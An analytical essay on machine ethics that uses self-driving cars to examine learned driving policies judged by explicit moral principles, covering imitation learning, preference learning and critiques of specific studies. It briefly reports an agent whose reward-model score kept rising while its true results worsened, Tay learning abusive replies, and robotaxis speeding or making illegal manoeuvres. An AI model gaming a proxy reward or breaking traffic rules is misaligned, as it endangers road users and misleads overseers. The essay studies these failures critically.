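# Judging Learned Machine Behaviour by Explicit Ethical Principles, with Self-Driving Cars as the Test Case

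## The proposal and its background

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways. Researchers have mostly either let a machine learn its behaviour from people or built one that follows written moral principles. They can also combine the two approaches, so that the machine learns how to act and people judge its decisions against principles they stated in advance. Self-driving cars are a natural test of this combination, since they learn much of their driving from data and their errors can injure strangers.

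Suppose a car that learned to drive from recordings of human drivers has no room to brake when the traffic ahead stops suddenly. It swerves, hits the vehicle in the next lane and pushes it into oncoming traffic. Its own passengers are unhurt, and nothing in the car has malfunctioned. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes this as something a human driver might do to avoid his own collision, so a system that copies people closely could well do it too. Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who has worked with Ford on automated driving, argues in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* that the core of the social contract among drivers is a duty of care to other road users. The car drove normally by the standard of its training data, but it violated this duty by moving a danger from its own passengers onto someone who had no part in it.

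### Learning, principles and hybrids

Bottom-up learning means acquiring behaviour from examples, feedback or trial and error, without stated moral rules. The car above is a bottom-up system, and so is Delphi, a language model that learned to give moral verdicts from 1.7 million human annotations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) still uses Delphi as the standard example.

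A top-down principle is a moral rule or theory that people state explicitly before the system acts. It can be as narrow as "Obey posted speed limits" or as broad as "Never cause harm to a human being" (both examples are from Allen, Wallach and Smit, *Why Machine Ethics?*, 2006). A hybrid approach is any design that uses both learned behaviour and explicit principles.

Each pure approach has a fairly clear drawback. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 48 ethical machines and credited top-down designs with predictable behaviour, because the guidelines are fixed beforehand. But people rarely hold their moral knowledge in a form precise enough for a computer, and some of it is lost or distorted when they encode it. A learning system avoids that problem but may learn the wrong rule, or fail in situations unlike its training data.

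In *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a May 2016 seminar, Fisher, List and colleagues add an advantage for each approach. Engineers who write the moral reasoning in symbols can in principle prove mathematically that it works as intended. Training can start without a finished moral theory, because a rich enough collection of moral problems with the right answers can take its place. But someone has to supply those answers, and moral philosophers disagree about many of them. A trained system may also be unable to explain why its choices are moral, and many people regard being able to do so as part of being a moral agent.

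### Where the classification came from

The founding papers grew out of the technical question of whether ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed. The philosopher Colin Allen described how he came to it in an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010). He worked on animal minds and had studied artificial intelligence but was not an ethicist, so he recruited a colleague who was, Gary Varner. Allen, Varner and Jason Zinser published the result in 2000 as "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent". They thought top-down approaches were safer than some of the alternatives because top-down approaches promise "an idealistic standard to govern the actions of AMAs" (artificial moral agents). They also considered a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's actions from a person's.

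Three moral theories recur in this literature. Under Bentham's utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone it affects. Kantian ethics bases rightness on duties that could hold for everyone and forbids using a person merely as a means. Intentions also matter in Kantian ethics, so someone who tries to deceive a colleague but accidentally tells the truth has still acted wrongly. In 1930, W. D. Ross proposed several basic duties that don't derive from a single principle. Each of these prima facie duties binds us unless a weightier one conflicts with it, and Ross thought that when duties conflict, we can have at best a probable opinion about what to do.

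In 2005 Allen, Smit and Wallach, in *Artificial Morality*, gave the three approaches their current names. Their aim was modest: to design agents that act *as if* they were moral agents, whether or not machines have minds. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Wallach and Allen's later book, *Moral Machines*, the two ask only for "functional morality", meaning that an agent regulates its behaviour in light of the harms it may cause and the duties it may neglect. *Artificial Morality* also observed that different strategies call for different criteria of success. Designers who set out to satisfy a theory can check the result against that theory, while those who train a machine on examples must first decide what would count as success.

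The same three authors explained in the 2006 article why neither pure approach satisfied them. Allen and colleagues wrote that moral principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none at all. Some principles also seem impossible to compute, because an action's consequences continue indefinitely and a program that tried to add them all up would never finish. Training a machine as one raises a child seemed more practicable to them, but that process is not very reliable at producing moral humans, and they saw no particular reason to trust it more with machines. They were therefore interested in combining the two approaches, which, in their 2005 wording (quoted by Tolmeijer and colleagues), embody "different aspects of what we commonly consider a sophisticated moral sensibility".

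Two decades later, researchers still use the classification and still argue over much the same difficulties. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) starts from the fact that no ethical theory is accepted widely enough for engineers simply to implement it. It also points out that learning methods are less neutral than they look, because a designer who teaches a machine by attaching numerical rewards to outcomes has already leaned towards judging actions by their consequences. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) reports the complaint that some hybrids combine the rigidity of rules with the opacity of learning and still have no coherent moral framework. *Principles2Plan* (2025) notes that most hybrids still need a great deal of manual work to encode the rules or examples.

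Some of this criticism is really about the word "hybrid", which means that a system contains both learning and principles but doesn't specify what the principles are for.

### Producing, limiting and judging decisions

Designers can use a principle to *produce* decisions. In that case it sits inside the calculation that picks the action. Goodall gives a simple version for a car that is about to crash and must choose a path:

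$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible outcomes of one path, $s(x)$ is the severity of an outcome and $P(x \mid X)$ is its probability if the car takes that path. The car computes $f$ for every path it can find and takes the path with the lowest value. If $s$ counts the other driver's injuries as heavily as the passengers', pushing another car into oncoming traffic will usually give a high $f$. Goodall regards the paths and probabilities as the most technically complex part of the method. He considers the severity function the hardest part morally, because it has to reduce death, injury and property damage to comparable numbers.

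A principle can also *limit* decisions. The system chooses an action by any method, and a separate rule blocks the action if it is unacceptable. Fisher and colleagues speak of pre-checking the system's actions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on such designs, pairs a learning agent called Pinocchio, which tries only to increase its own reward, with a normative governor called Jiminy, which advises it. In 2006, Allen and colleagues distinguished hard constraints, which the system may never violate, from soft constraints, which it may relax to pursue other goals. They matched hard constraints to absolute duties and soft ones to prima facie duties like Ross's.

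Finally, people can use a principle to *judge* decisions without changing the system that makes them. For example, a crash investigator might ask whether the swerving car met its duty of care, or an engineer might score a thousand simulated drives. A principle used this way is called an evaluation ideal here, whether or not it also helps to produce the decisions, as long as it is explicit. Tolmeijer and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their survey between machines that judge an action and machines that select one. They treat restriction as a kind of selection, but it should be a separate category because a rule that can reject a bad manoeuvre may be useless for finding a good one.

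An older distinction in moral philosophy explains why these uses are separable. Philosophers distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, which is what makes an action right, from a *decision procedure*, which is the method an agent uses to choose. The two can differ within a single theory. A utilitarian may hold that well-being alone makes actions right and still advise people against calculating it every time they act, because following sensible rules of thumb produces more of it. Peter Railton's "sophisticated consequentialism" of 1984 is the well-known statement of such a view.

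The distinction has a formal counterpart in work by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, which Fisher and colleagues summarise. They represent what a moral theory recommends as a *rightness function*. It takes a set of feasible options, call it $K$, and returns the permissible ones, $R(K)$, a subset of $K$. Now let $\pi$ be a policy, the learned function that maps a situation to an action. The policy satisfies the theory if

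$$\pi(K) \in R(K) \quad \text{for every } K \text{ it meets.}$$

That condition does not depend on how $\pi$ came about. The policy may have learned from human drivers, from trial and error, or from a mixture, and it may contain no representation of morality. The condition leaves out the reasons a moral theory gives for why an action is right, and rival theories can permit exactly the same actions for different reasons. The seminar participants left open whether a machine needs to get the reasons right too.

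The standard objections to top-down ethics therefore seem stronger against some uses of principles than others. The objection about computation is strongest against a decision procedure, because a car has only a fraction of a second to choose. An investigator can take a month to compare the chosen action with a handful of alternatives. The objection still has some force, because a utilitarian verdict on a swerve depends on an estimate of what would have happened had the car braked instead.

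Judging hardly eases the worry about conflict, because two principles that support incompatible actions will also support incompatible verdicts, however much time the judge has. Context makes judging difficult too. In an example from *Principles2Plan*, beneficence (doing good to others) might justify an unauthorised shortcut when a passenger urgently needs a hospital, but favour following the ordinary traffic rules on a leisure trip, so someone who knew only the car's route could not tell whether it had acted well.

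### The first proposal for cars

Where an ethical principle can be applied in a self-driving car depends on how the car's software is organised. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, divide the software into perception, decision-making and control. Perception turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings. Decision-making covers the choice of route, manoeuvres such as changing lane, and the exact motion. Control converts that motion into steering angles and speeds. Engineers usually add a prediction step between perception and decision-making, to estimate where other road users will be in the next few seconds. The decision-making software then chooses a trajectory, which is a path and the speeds along it. The alternative to this modular design is an end-to-end system, in which one neural network goes from sensor data straight to a trajectory or to steering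 commands. An early forerunner was Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN, a small network that, as Goodall recounts, learned to steer from two minutes of human driving. A rule about pedestrians can be applied in a modular system because perception has already labelled them, but an end-to-end network may not provide such labels.

Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, was among the first to apply the hybrid idea to self-driving cars. He began by arguing that even a flawless automated car will sometimes crash. For example, a car waiting at a traffic light with vehicles on every side cannot avoid a truck coming up behind it with a distracted driver. In the seconds before a crash, the car follows logic that somebody wrote months or years earlier, whereas a human driver decides on the spot. Goodall proposed building that logic in three phases.

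Phase 1 would use only explicit rules. Developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would agree on them publicly, to discourage carmakers from favouring their own customers too heavily. The rules would state principles most people accept: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users come first. A separate safety metric would settle cases where two options lead to similar injuries. If the rules conflict or do not cover the situation, the car would brake and take evasive action.

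These rules leave a lot undecided. In one of Goodall's examples, a bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but only for itself; it can hit the bus head-on, which means a moderate crash for both; or it can try to squeeze past, with a small chance of avoiding a crash and a large chance of a severe collision. The car cannot determine from a ranking of harms how much a small chance of escape is worth.

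Phase 2 adds learning, partly for this reason. Goodall compared ethics with translation, where programs that learned from examples had overtaken those built on experts' rules, and he suspected that learning would also help wherever people cannot articulate what they know. Engineers would train a neural network on simulations and on recordings of crashes and near-crashes. Human judges would score how ethical each possible action was, without the time pressure of a real accident. Goodall included the scores so that the network would learn how people think they should behave, rather than copy drivers who save themselves at a stranger's expense. The Phase 1 rules would stay in force as boundaries.

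Phase 3 requires the system to explain its decisions in natural language. Goodall hoped to use rule extraction, which approximates a network's behaviour with symbolic rules that people can read. He conceded that some decisions could not be expressed as rules and that some rules would be too complex to help. He wanted explanations because engineers cannot correct a car's behaviour after a crash if they cannot find out why it acted as it did, and because a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers inside a network, where it might be detected only through long-term crash statistics.

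Goodall called the phases theoretical and tested none of them. Lim and Taeihagh later warned that a system which constructs its own rules might override the constraints its programmers gave it, which is a good reason to keep the boundaries outside the part that learns. Goodall assigned the network to the situations that the Phase 1 rules do not cover, so those rules cannot be used to judge it there. The only standard left is the scores that people gave during training, and better engineering would not close this gap.

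## What a driving system learns from human behaviour and human judgements

Goodall wanted his Phase 2 network to learn from recordings of drivers and from the scores of human judges. Developers and researchers still use both kinds of data, and a car learns different things from each. A recording of someone rolling through a stop sign does not mark the manoeuvre as wrong, but a person scoring the same drive can penalise it.

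### Learning from driving

Imitation learning trains a policy to do what human drivers did. Engineers cut recordings of human driving into $N$ moments. Each moment $i$ supplies a state $s_i$, which is the situation, and the action $a_i$ that the driver took in it. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of the field, the state commonly includes sensor data or a view of the scene from above, together with the car's own motion. The policy $\pi_\theta$ proposes an action for each state, and training adjusts its internal numbers $\theta$ to make the average error as small as possible:

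$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

The function $\ell$ measures how far the proposed action is from the driver's. Suppose a driver did 38 mph in a 30 mph zone and the policy proposes 30. The error is then 8 mph, and training pushes the policy towards 38. The formula has no term for the speed limit or for anyone's safety, so these affect the policy only as far as they affected the drivers.

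A policy that scores well on recordings can still drive badly, because on the road its own actions determine what it sees next. A small steering error may take the car to a position that no human driver in the data was ever in. The policy then has no example to copy, and the errors grow. DAgger (dataset aggregation) addresses this by alternately letting the policy drive and having an expert supply the right action for the situations it reached. A related problem arises when a company collects its data in one city and deploys the car in another. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) mentions refinement by reinforcement learning as one remedy, but proposes getting more from each recording by also copying the other vehicles that the recording car observed. Its selection criterion favours informative and diverse driving, which is not necessarily careful, and nobody chose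 those drivers as experts.

In reinforcement learning, as Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, describe it, an agent tries out actions and revises its policy to maximise a numerical reward. Somebody has to supply the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from human behaviour to find one. Engineers list features of a trajectory $\tau$ that drivers might care about, such as time lost or distance from a cyclist, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $R_w(\tau) = w \cdot \phi(\tau)$. In a common version, they also assume that drivers choose better trajectories more often:

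$$P(\tau) \propto e^{R_w(\tau)}$$

Training then finds the weights $w$ that make the recorded trajectories most probable. For example, if drivers squeeze past a cyclist three times out of four and otherwise wait behind her, the reward for squeezing past must exceed the reward for waiting by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. A planner can use the learned reward function to look for trajectories that score well, even on roads that nobody recorded.

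This transfers better than copied actions, but it requires an assumption about why people drive as they do. The drivers who squeezed past may have cared a lot about their time, or they may have misjudged the gap. The recordings fit both explanations. A method that assumes drivers mostly choose what they value will treat the misjudgement as a preference, and the planner will then optimise for it.

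### Which habits deployed cars copy

Tesla is the clearest public example of a company that sells end-to-end learned driving. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla moved city driving to an end-to-end network earlier in 2024, then replaced the last of its hand-written driving commands at the end of September. The product, FSD (Supervised), still requires an attentive driver. Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing for European approval, states that the network at the core of FSD learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Trained operators drove about two million miles by hand to produce training data for Europe.

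*Cars that learn from humans*, a passage from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, recounts that by early 2023 an earlier version of Tesla's self-driving network had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. Shroff, who worked on the network at Tesla, explained that the company used recordings only of people who "handled a situation well", and that human labellers assessed the videos. The network's imitation of drivers therefore already depended on human judgement. But "well" is not a stated rule, and a labeller could easily approve of a driver who rolled smoothly through an empty junction.

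Speeding is the best-documented habit. Tesla asked European regulators to let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to keep up with surrounding traffic. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, describes this more narrowly, saying that the car adapts to other traffic if the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. To support its request, Tesla took 708 random samples from its European test fleet in which the car was above the detected limit. It excluded those at very low speeds, and in 668 of the remaining 680, the car was going no faster than the median of the traffic around it. Since Tesla selected only samples above the limit, the study cannot show how often the car speeds. It also uses the surrounding drivers as its standard, so a car that keeps pace with speeding drivers does well.

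Not everyone accepted that standard. According to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Supervised in Europe*, which draws on emails obtained by Reuters, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency was "quite surprised" that the system permits speeding and thought regulators should not allow it. Electrek also reported excessive speeding in version 14 of the software, which Tesla released in October 2025. At least part of this behaviour is a design decision, not just a habit the network picked up, because Tesla openly requested the exemption and its samples come from a function that raises the car's maximum speed above the detected limit.

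The evidence on rolling stops is contradictory. According to ArenaEV, Tesla had to recall a test version of FSD that allowed them in 2022, but that was two years before the switch to a fully end-to-end network. ArenaEV also relayed user reports that a new "Mad Max" mode, introduced in October 2025, rolled through stop signs and drove more than 15 mph over the limit, but Notebookcheck wrote that the same mode stops fully at every stop sign. In Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities, the car passed 92.9% of 2,707 encounters with stop signs, compared with 99.2% at intersections. A failure means that the safety driver intervened, and the car might have either made a rolling stop or missed the sign altogether.

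There seems to be no public evidence either way on close following. Tesla lists keeping a safe distance among the things its network learned from human driving.

When a self-driving car behaves like a human driver, that is poor evidence that it absorbed the behaviour from its data, as the case of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Bindley also saw one change lanes without signalling, and a San Francisco resident told her about a rolling stop that a friend had described. Waymo told Bindley that it had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", because overly passive cars disrupted busy streets, and that it designs them to stop fully at stop signs. electrive's *Waymo's driving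 style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) describes the same change and the earlier complaints about cars stuck behind badly parked vehicles. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. Drivers are not supposed to cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, and Waymo's cars now cross the line in that situation, as most people would.

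More assertive driving doesn't necessarily mean more crashes. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) covers a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities. This is strong evidence about overall safety but limited evidence about particular habits, because crash rates don't include illegal U-turns that cause no crash.

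To show that a car had copied a habit, a researcher would need to know how common the habit was in the training recordings. She could then remove the recordings that show it, retrain the network and see whether the habit disappeared. Only the companies have the data, and none of them appears to have published such a test.

### Asking people what the car should do

Instead of watching people drive, researchers can ask them how a car should behave. The largest attempt was Moral Machine, a website that presented visitors with a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Each session contained 13 dilemmas in which the car would kill one of two groups, and the visitor chose which. The two options differed in who the victims were, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The 20 types of character included a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a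 female doctor and a dog.

The researchers behind the site wanted to understand how people make such choices. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the answers to build a system that could choose for a car. They had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome by a list of numbers $x$, such as how many doctors die, and estimated for each voter a list of weights $\beta$ for these numbers. The higher the weighted sum $\beta \cdot x$, the more acceptable the outcome is to that voter. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model gives only a probability that the voter prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $z$:

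$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two outcomes are equally acceptable. An emergency leaves no time to run a million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged everyone's weights in advance into a single list, $\bar\beta$. The car then picks the available outcome with the highest $\bar\beta \cdot x$. They proved that this outcome would also win under a large family of voting rules applied to the averaged model. They intended the system only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle it.

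Averaging voters' weights can give a different result from counting their votes. For example, if $\beta \cdot (x - z)$ is 1, 1 and −3 for three voters choosing between outcomes $x$ and $z$, two of them probably prefer $x$, and the average probability of preferring $x$ is 0.56. But the average of the weighted sums is −1/3, so the averaged model picks $z$, because the third voter has a stronger preference. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choice with a vote among the individual models in 3,000 test cases. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten.

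These figures measure how well one model summarises many others, not moral accuracy. They also do not show that the individual models match the people. Each voter had made only about 14 choices. In the team's simulations, 30 choices per voter led to the right winner 84.3% of the time and 100 choices to 92.4%. Kim and colleagues later predicted the Moral Machine answers more accurately by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's weights.

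Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that visitors might be poorly informed or answer carelessly, and expected much of this noise to cancel out. Random mistakes do cancel out in a large average, but a prejudice that most voters share does not. The survey also specified exactly who would die under each option, so it did not measure how people weigh a small chance of escape against a large chance of a severe crash, which was the difficulty in Goodall's example of the bus on the bridge.

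### From comparisons to a reward

Preference learning also starts from choices between two options, but it usually pools them to train one reward model, a learned function that scores actions. People look at two behaviours, $A$ and $B$, and say which is better. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects their choices to the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

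$R(A)$ is the total score of the actions in $A$. Suppose the model gives 2 to waiting behind a cyclist and 1 to squeezing past her. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that people will prefer waiting with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. If they prefer it nine times out of ten, training widens the difference until it reaches $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise its score. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

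For two options, learning a reward from human judgements uses the same calculation as inverse reinforcement learning, but the data are people's stated preferences instead of their behaviour. A driver who squeezes past cyclists every morning may well prefer waiting when she sees the two manoeuvres side by side. The reward learned from her judgement would then have the opposite sign to the one learned from her driving.

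Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, because only the difference between scores matters. A reward model trained this way can therefore rank two manoeuvres, even when both are reckless, but its scores have no natural point below which a manoeuvre is unacceptable.

### The Ethical Decision Head

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026), from Stony Brook University, applies this method to unavoidable crashes. The team designed a component that takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision and either keeps the car on course or swerves left or right. They used 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, and gave each one to the agent as a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The agent made one decision per scenario and did no driving, even in simulation.

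Human judgements entered the experiment twice. The team wrote a codebook of rules that assigned a correct answer to every scenario. Its utilitarian label was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians. Separately, two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied Kantian or utilitarian ethics, compared pairs of behaviours and chose the more ethical one. Their choices trained a Bradley-Terry reward model, which supplied most of the agent's reward:

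$$R_{\text{total}} = 0.3\,R_{\text{base}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{learned}} + \lambda R_{\text{explicit}}$$

$R_{\text{base}}$ encodes basic safety constraints, and $R_{\text{learned}}$ is the reward model. $R_{\text{explicit}}$ is a penalty for violating the chosen moral theory, but it was off by default ($\lambda = 0$). With that setting, the team used the utilitarian principle to judge the agent but not to train it.

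The agent trained with human feedback matched the utilitarian label in 17 of 40 test cases (42.5%). Mbrice and colleagues then removed the raters and trained the agent directly on the environment's reward, and accuracy peaked at 90.3%. In a Kantian version, the correct answer was "maintain course" in every scenario, so an agent could score 100% without using its input. They therefore treated this version only as a check that the training software worked.

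They conclude that human feedback teaches ethics "as humans live it" rather than as philosophers define it. In their account, the agent departed from the utilitarian answer in about half the scenarios because the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction. They connect this with omission bias, the well-documented tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from failing to act. This is a plausible explanation of human judgements, but the experiment provides little support for it.

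The agent scored lower than a very simple rule would. The utilitarian label was "swerve left" in 100 of the 200 scenarios, "maintain course" in 60 and "swerve right" in 40, so a car that always swerved left would match half of them. The trained agent never swerved left. Omission bias could explain a reluctance to swerve, but not why the agent swerved right and never left. A policy that stopped choosing one action early in training would behave in much the same way. The test set is also small, with 17 successes in 40 cases, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 58%. That range includes both the 50% from always swerving left and the 33% from random guessing.

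Self-sacrifice is also a poor explanation for the agent's departures from the utilitarian label. The label counts only pedestrians, not passengers, although utilitarianism as Bentham understood it counts everyone. A car that sacrificed its passengers to save people on the street would therefore usually match the label. When the agent departed from the label, it chose an action that hit at least as many pedestrians as the labelled action would have.

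Mbrice and colleagues also report that the reward model overfitted. As training went on, the agent's score from the reward model levelled off at a high value while its results by the utilitarian standard kept getting worse. They attribute this to the reward model fitting noise in the raters' preferences. They also claim that the model faithfully learned the raters' ethics, which it did not do if it was fitting noise. The team could detect the problem only because it had a standard separate from the reward model.

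The 90.3% and the 42.5% aren't directly comparable, because the first is the highest point on a training curve and the second is a test result at the end of training. The 90.3% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 40 or 200. Removing the raters left the agent with a reward that apparently already favoured the labelled answers. Its success shows that it could learn the task from a suitable reward, which helps locate the fault somewhere in the human-feedback pipeline. The fault could be in the raters' values, the small number of raters or the training of the reward model.

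Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters cannot represent people in general. The experiment also did not compare the principles a person endorses with the behaviour that person rewards, because the codebook and the preferences came from separate exercises and nobody asked the raters which principle they accepted. A direct test would take fairly little work. The team could count how often the raters chose self-sacrifice in the raw comparisons, and check whether the reward model predicts comparisons it was not trained on. The paper reports neither figure.

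## Whether learned behaviour needs a standard that does not come from the data

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that every system that learns its values from people needs a separate standard, as the Ethical Decision Head did. They begin with an ambiguity in the word "values", which can mean what people happen to prefer or ethical principles that someone can reasonably defend. Observing people reveals their preferences, but Kim and colleagues deny that it can reveal which principles are defensible. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

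1. Training data describe what people do, prefer or believe.
2. No conclusion about what someone ought to do follows validly from descriptive premises alone.
3. Human judgement is biased, and so is the judgement of professional ethicists.
4. Therefore people must evaluate a learning system, and even its training data, by principles with an independent justification.

Their example of what can go wrong is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned conversation from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and Tay successfully learned to reply in kind.

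Kim and colleagues think some hybrids have the same problem. If engineers use rules only as limits, as in Goodall's second phase, the system may rely on learned moral norms that nobody has justified when it faces cases the rules don't cover. In Kim and colleagues' own design, learning supplies only facts, and the principles determine which facts matter.

### Testing the premises

The premise about data is plainly true of recordings but less obviously true of labels. A rater who marks a drive as reckless is making a moral judgement, although it is a plain fact that she made it. A developer who trains on her label as the correct answer assumes that she is right, which is already a normative assumption (a claim about what ought to be so). Tesla made a similar assumption when it kept only recordings of people who had handled a situation well. Most training sets therefore include moral assumptions,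 usually unstated.

Kim and colleagues state the premise about logic in the philosopher Daniel Singer's words: "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion". The word "relevantly" excludes trick cases, such as the inference from "most drivers speed" to "either most drivers speed or speeding is wrong", which is logically valid but gives nobody any guidance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers still disagree about how robust the gap between "is" and "ought" is, but this version is modest and hard to deny.

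The argument also proves less than Kim and colleagues need. A premise such as "machines ought to have our values no matter what" would close the gap. They accept that this works logically, but reply that the premise then needs justification. So does any principle they might prefer, since Kant's ethics does not follow from descriptive facts either. Every system rests on some normative premise, but that premise does not have to come from moral theory. Validity is also a demanding test, since a witness's testimony is evidence even though it doesn't logically guarantee what she reports. People's careful moral verdicts might be evidence in the same way if they are fairly reliable.

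The argument therefore depends mostly on bias. Kim and colleagues cite research on "bounded ethicality", in which unconscious influences lead people to act against their own moral beliefs. For example, people favour their own group and fail to notice their own misconduct. Using ethicists as raters would not solve the problem, because several studies found that irrelevant factors sway their verdicts as much as lay people's. *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2017) describes a driving example from an experiment by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. Most respondents wanted driverless cars to sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but they wanted their own car to put them first.

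Some biases can be detected without a moral theory. If a rater changes her judgment about whether a car should swerve when she imagines herself inside it, anyone who compares her answers can see that they conflict, though not which one to keep. A prejudice that nearly everyone applies consistently is harder to detect because it produces no conflicting answers, and finding it requires a standard from outside the data.

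Kim and colleagues also say it would be "viciously circular" to let a learning system generate the principles for evaluating its own data. That is right if the principles come only from those data. But Goodall planned to have judges score, without time pressure, what drivers had done in a panic, and such scores could correct the recordings without moral theory. They would not correct a prejudice that the judges shared with the drivers. A standard can be more or less independent of the data, and a developer needs a more independent one where a bias is widespread.

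The bias argument applies to moral theory too. Philosophers commonly test a theory by asking whether its verdicts on particular cases seem right, which is also a human judgement. Kim and colleagues refer readers to the philosophical literature for a defence of their principles, so they have not shown that the principles are free of the biases they attribute to other people. A written principle still has an advantage over learned weights because critics can read and challenge it before anyone builds a car that uses it.

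### Moral judgement without principles

Moral particularists deny that getting things right depends on moral principles at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests Aristotle as their forefather, since he held that no theory could cover every case and that "judgment depends on perception". A common example is killing in self-defence, which a defender of principles can treat as an exception to "killing is wrong". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists still disagree with her when the amended principle gives the right verdict. They hold that the features of the particular case settle whether the act was wrong.

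If particularists are right, Kim and colleagues cannot have the kind of standard they want. They reply that particularists readily grant that people use rules in moral reasoning, and that a rule-based theory need not be one-size-fits-all. This reply is insufficient, because a particularist can agree that people use rules and still think the rules are false.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. The philosopher Guarini examined this suggestion by training a small network, the Moral Case Classifier, on cases in which Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with various motives and consequences. The network takes in each case phrase by phrase. Guarini gave it no moral rules and trained it to output 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. He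 used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing.

To interpret what the network had learned, Guarini distinguished two readings of a rule such as "killing is wrong". Read as a *total standard*, the rule makes every killing wrong, while as a *contributory standard* it makes killing always count against an act, though other features may outweigh it. He then tested the network on incomplete cases. It classified the bare sentence "Jack kills Jill", which it had never received in training, as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless filler in a case where Jill frees herself from a burden that someone imposed on her, the network classified the case as permissible. Given the complete sentences, it classified killing to escape such a burden as impermissible in all 37 cases, and allowing someone to die for the same reason as permissible in all 37.

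He also examined the network's internal representations of the cases, which are points in a 24-dimensional space. By one statistical measure of distance, killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the final output was "impermissible". Guarini explains that killing counts against an act and escaping a burden counts in its favour throughout the network, but their relative weight changes before the output. This pattern would be hard to explain if, as a strong form of particularism would suggest, the network treated "killing to escape a burden" as an indivisible whole.

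The study shows that learning from examples doesn't rule out principles, because a network can acquire something like them without anyone stating them, but it doesn't show that morality itself has principles. The network's cases involved only two people and 14 motives and consequences, and Guarini called his analysis preliminary. Someone also had to decide which training cases were permissible, and if those decisions followed contributory standards, the network would probably reproduce those standards.

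Guarini holds that principles let people check quick verdicts. Someone who states a standard that was implicit in the network may find that it conflicts with some of the network's classifications, and can then revise either the standard or the classifications. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* adds that the standard should be "surveyable", meaning limited in length and complexity. A standard extracted this way still summarises the training labels, so if the labels are prejudiced, the standard will be too, though the prejudice may be easier to see.

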